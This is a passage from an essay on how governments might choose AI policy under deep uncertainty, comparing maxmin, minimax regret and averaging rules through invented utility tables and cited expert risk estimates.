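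Others recommend looking for policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) assesses this idea, called robust satisficing, as a norm for long-term policy, and discusses it together with Robust Decision Making, a set of tools from the RAND Corporation. Lempert, who led the development of those tools, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that they suit times when both experts and officials are sure to be surprised. A forum series, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, introduces similar methods to AI governance researchers. These works are about how to analyse policies, not which AI policy is best.

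Engineers have also built maxmin into AI systems. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. The first pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The agent always takes the second option, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. This rule applies to the agent's own choices, not to how governments should treat AI.

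### What the economic models would need

Economists who study AI risk usually work with one set of probabilities. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head.

By the same arithmetic, removing the 0.12 percent risk estimated by the sceptics in the previous section would be worth $12,000 per person, and removing the concerned group's 20 percent risk would be worth $2 million, more than most people could ever pay. No policy removes the whole risk, so neither figure is the value of a policy. A calculation with several models would need each camp's estimate of how much each policy would reduce the risk.

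Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a risky technology if society can learn about the risks over time. They find that gradual adoption is best. According to the published version's abstract, faster growth even calls for slower adoption if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. To add a second camp to this model, an economist would need that camp's views on how large the damage would be, how soon anyone would notice it, and whether society could still change course.

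In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can readily supply such figures. Analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, whereas drug regulators already know what liver damage looks like and only have to estimate how often a drug causes it.

### An invented example

Suppose a government can let AI development continue as it is, require strong safeguards, or halt it. The expected utilities below are invented and don't come from any survey:

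| | Continue | Strong safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried camp | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Unworried camp | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| Equal-weight average | 55 | 65 | 55 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Largest regret | 50 | 20 | 50 |

Averaging, maxmin and minimax regret all select safeguards. So does alpha-maxmin if α is above 0.25; below that, it selects continuing.

Now suppose the worried camp thinks that safeguards would barely help, and scores them at 25 instead of 50. Nothing else changes:

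| | Continue | Strong safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 55 | 52.5 | 55 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Largest regret | 50 | 45 | 50 |

Maxmin now selects a halt, minimax regret still selects safeguards, and averaging ranks continuing and a halt equally. Under alpha-maxmin, continuing scores 90 − 70α and a halt scores 70 − 30α, so the government switches from continuing to a halt when α passes 0.5 and never chooses safeguards. Under the smooth rule with equal weights, any ambiguity aversion breaks the tie in favour of a halt, because its scores of 40 and 70 have the same average as the 20 and 90 for continuing but are closer together.

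The two versions differ only in how the worried camp scores safeguards. Minimax regret selects safeguards if that score is above 20, averaging if it is above 30, and maxmin if it is above 40. A survey that asked only how dangerous it would be to continue would get the same answers in both versions, so the government could not decide what to do from its results.

### The worst case depends on the policy

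Both camps' scores can affect maxmin's choice, not only those of the most alarmed camp. The lowest scores for continuing and for safeguards come from the worried camp, but the lowest score for a halt comes from the unworried camp. If the unworried camp expected a halt to do more harm and scored it at 15 instead of 40, maxmin would select safeguards even in the second version, because the lowest scores would be 25 for safeguards, 20 for continuing and 15 for a halt. Each camp therefore has a reason to exaggerate the harm from the policy it opposes.

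The worried camp is also divided in reality. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would agree to slow development, monitor computing power and share research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) collects the responses. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that the plan would work as written, because he thinks people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks a complete shutdown has better prospects. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown but thinks an agreement to maintain one would be unstable.

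Splitting the worried camp can change the choice again. In this version, the worried camp from the second version remains, but a new worried group scores continuing at 20, safeguards at 50 and a halt at only 20, because it expects the treaty to collapse and the race to resume. The lowest scores are now 20, 25 and 20, so maxmin returns to safeguards. The lowest score for a halt now comes from worried people rather than sceptics.

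MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes a different intermediate step, an "off switch". Governments would build the capacity to monitor and restrict advanced AI development before agreeing on whether to use it. MIRI expects this to appeal to people who do not share its fear of extinction, because it would also reduce the risks from terrorism and geopolitical instability. Whether the off switch would do well under maxmin depends on what sceptics think a government might do with such powers.

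Researchers rarely collect estimates for intermediate policies, but there are some partial examples. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort. These are one worried researcher's figures, and the plans describe different amounts of political will, which a government can't simply choose. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts about how effective various measures would be, but effectiveness ratings leave out what the measures would cost.

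The best precedent is a study of biological risks, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. These are the median expert's answers for 2028:

| Situation | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
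| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The median expert therefore thinks the two measures would remove nearly 90% of the added risk. A maxmin government would also need the individual answers, because the median doesn't show whether any expert expects the safeguards to fail.

### Can extreme stakes let one camp dictate the result?

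All the scores in the invented example are between 0 and 100. One could object that extinction belongs far below this scale, and that a camp that fears it would then always get its way. Suppose extinction would lower the score by a million points, and the worried camp thinks a halt would make extinction one percentage point less likely, an expected gain of 10,000 points. The unworried camp thinks a halt would only lower the score by 50 points. Maxmin selects the halt however little weight the worried camp deserves. Minimax regret also selects it, because a regret of 10,000 exceeds one of 50. Averaging selects it unless the worried camp's weight is below about half a percent.

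So ambiguity aversion is not the main source of the problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result without rival priors. Even when the long-run extinction risk seems almost negligible, its benevolent planner would give up a substantial share of consumption, especially if the planner is patient and AI brings fast growth. But ambiguity aversion can make the problem worse. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) gives examples in which the smooth rule differs substantially from expected utility only when the stakes are large.

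One reply is to put a limit on utility. If extinction can cost at most 100 points, lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth at most 1 point. An averaging government would then accept the 50-point cost only if it gave the worried camp a weight above 98 percent, and minimax regret would reject the halt. Maxmin would still select the halt, because it ignores the 50-point cost and counts only the 1-point gain in the worst model.

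The limit is an ethical choice. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that one argument from the value of future generations implies that we should reduce existential risk even if this demands extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think democratic governments cannot use that argument, and base the case for prevention on standard cost-benefit analysis instead. Someone who cares equally about all future people will object that such an analysis leaves out most of what makes extinction bad.

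Extinction may not be the worst case. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses the claim that risk aversion makes preventing extinction less desirable, because humanity's survival carries great risks of its own. If the set includes a future worse than extinction, maxmin could favour a policy that makes that future less likely over one that makes survival more likely.

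An admission test like those described earlier would protect maxmin better. Without one, a decision-maker using maxmin would have to compare a story in which continued AI development kills everyone with one in which a halt lets a secret project seize control of the world, and the choice would depend on invented details. Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure that could serve as such a test. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, with causes and possible countermeasures, and independent insurance underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain both complacency and excessive pessimism, because a detailed account of an implausible event gives the underwriters more to question.

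Confidence levels are of limited help, because Hill's rule uses a larger set of models when the stakes are higher. It therefore includes the most speculative models when the government is considering a halt, but leaves them out of smaller decisions, such as whether companies must report accidents.

### What to ask the experts

To apply the rules to real beliefs about AI, a survey would have to collect or fix the following:

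- **Policies.** A short list that includes intermediate options, with the length, enforcement and foreign participation of each one spelled out.
- **Outcomes.** Shared definitions and dates for extinction, lesser disasters, concentration of power, and the medical and economic benefits that a restriction might delay.
- **Probabilities.** Each expert's probability for every outcome under every policy. Experts should imagine that someone imposes the policy on the world as it is, so that they don't treat the policy as a sign that AI has become more dangerous.
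- **Values.** One utility scale for everybody, with any limit on it and the discount rate. The government has to supply this, not the experts.
- **Learning.** What each expert expects people to find out under each policy, by when, and whether the government could still change course.
- **Reliability.** Each expert's confidence in the answers, and the sources and assumptions that experts share, so that the government can group them into camps and choose weights if its rule needs them.

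With three policies and five outcomes, each expert would have to give 15 probabilities, or 30 if asked about two dates. Some of the answers could be rough. In the invented example, the government only needs to know whether the worried camp's score for safeguards is above the threshold for its rule, so a range of 45 to 60 would settle the choice as well as an exact 50.
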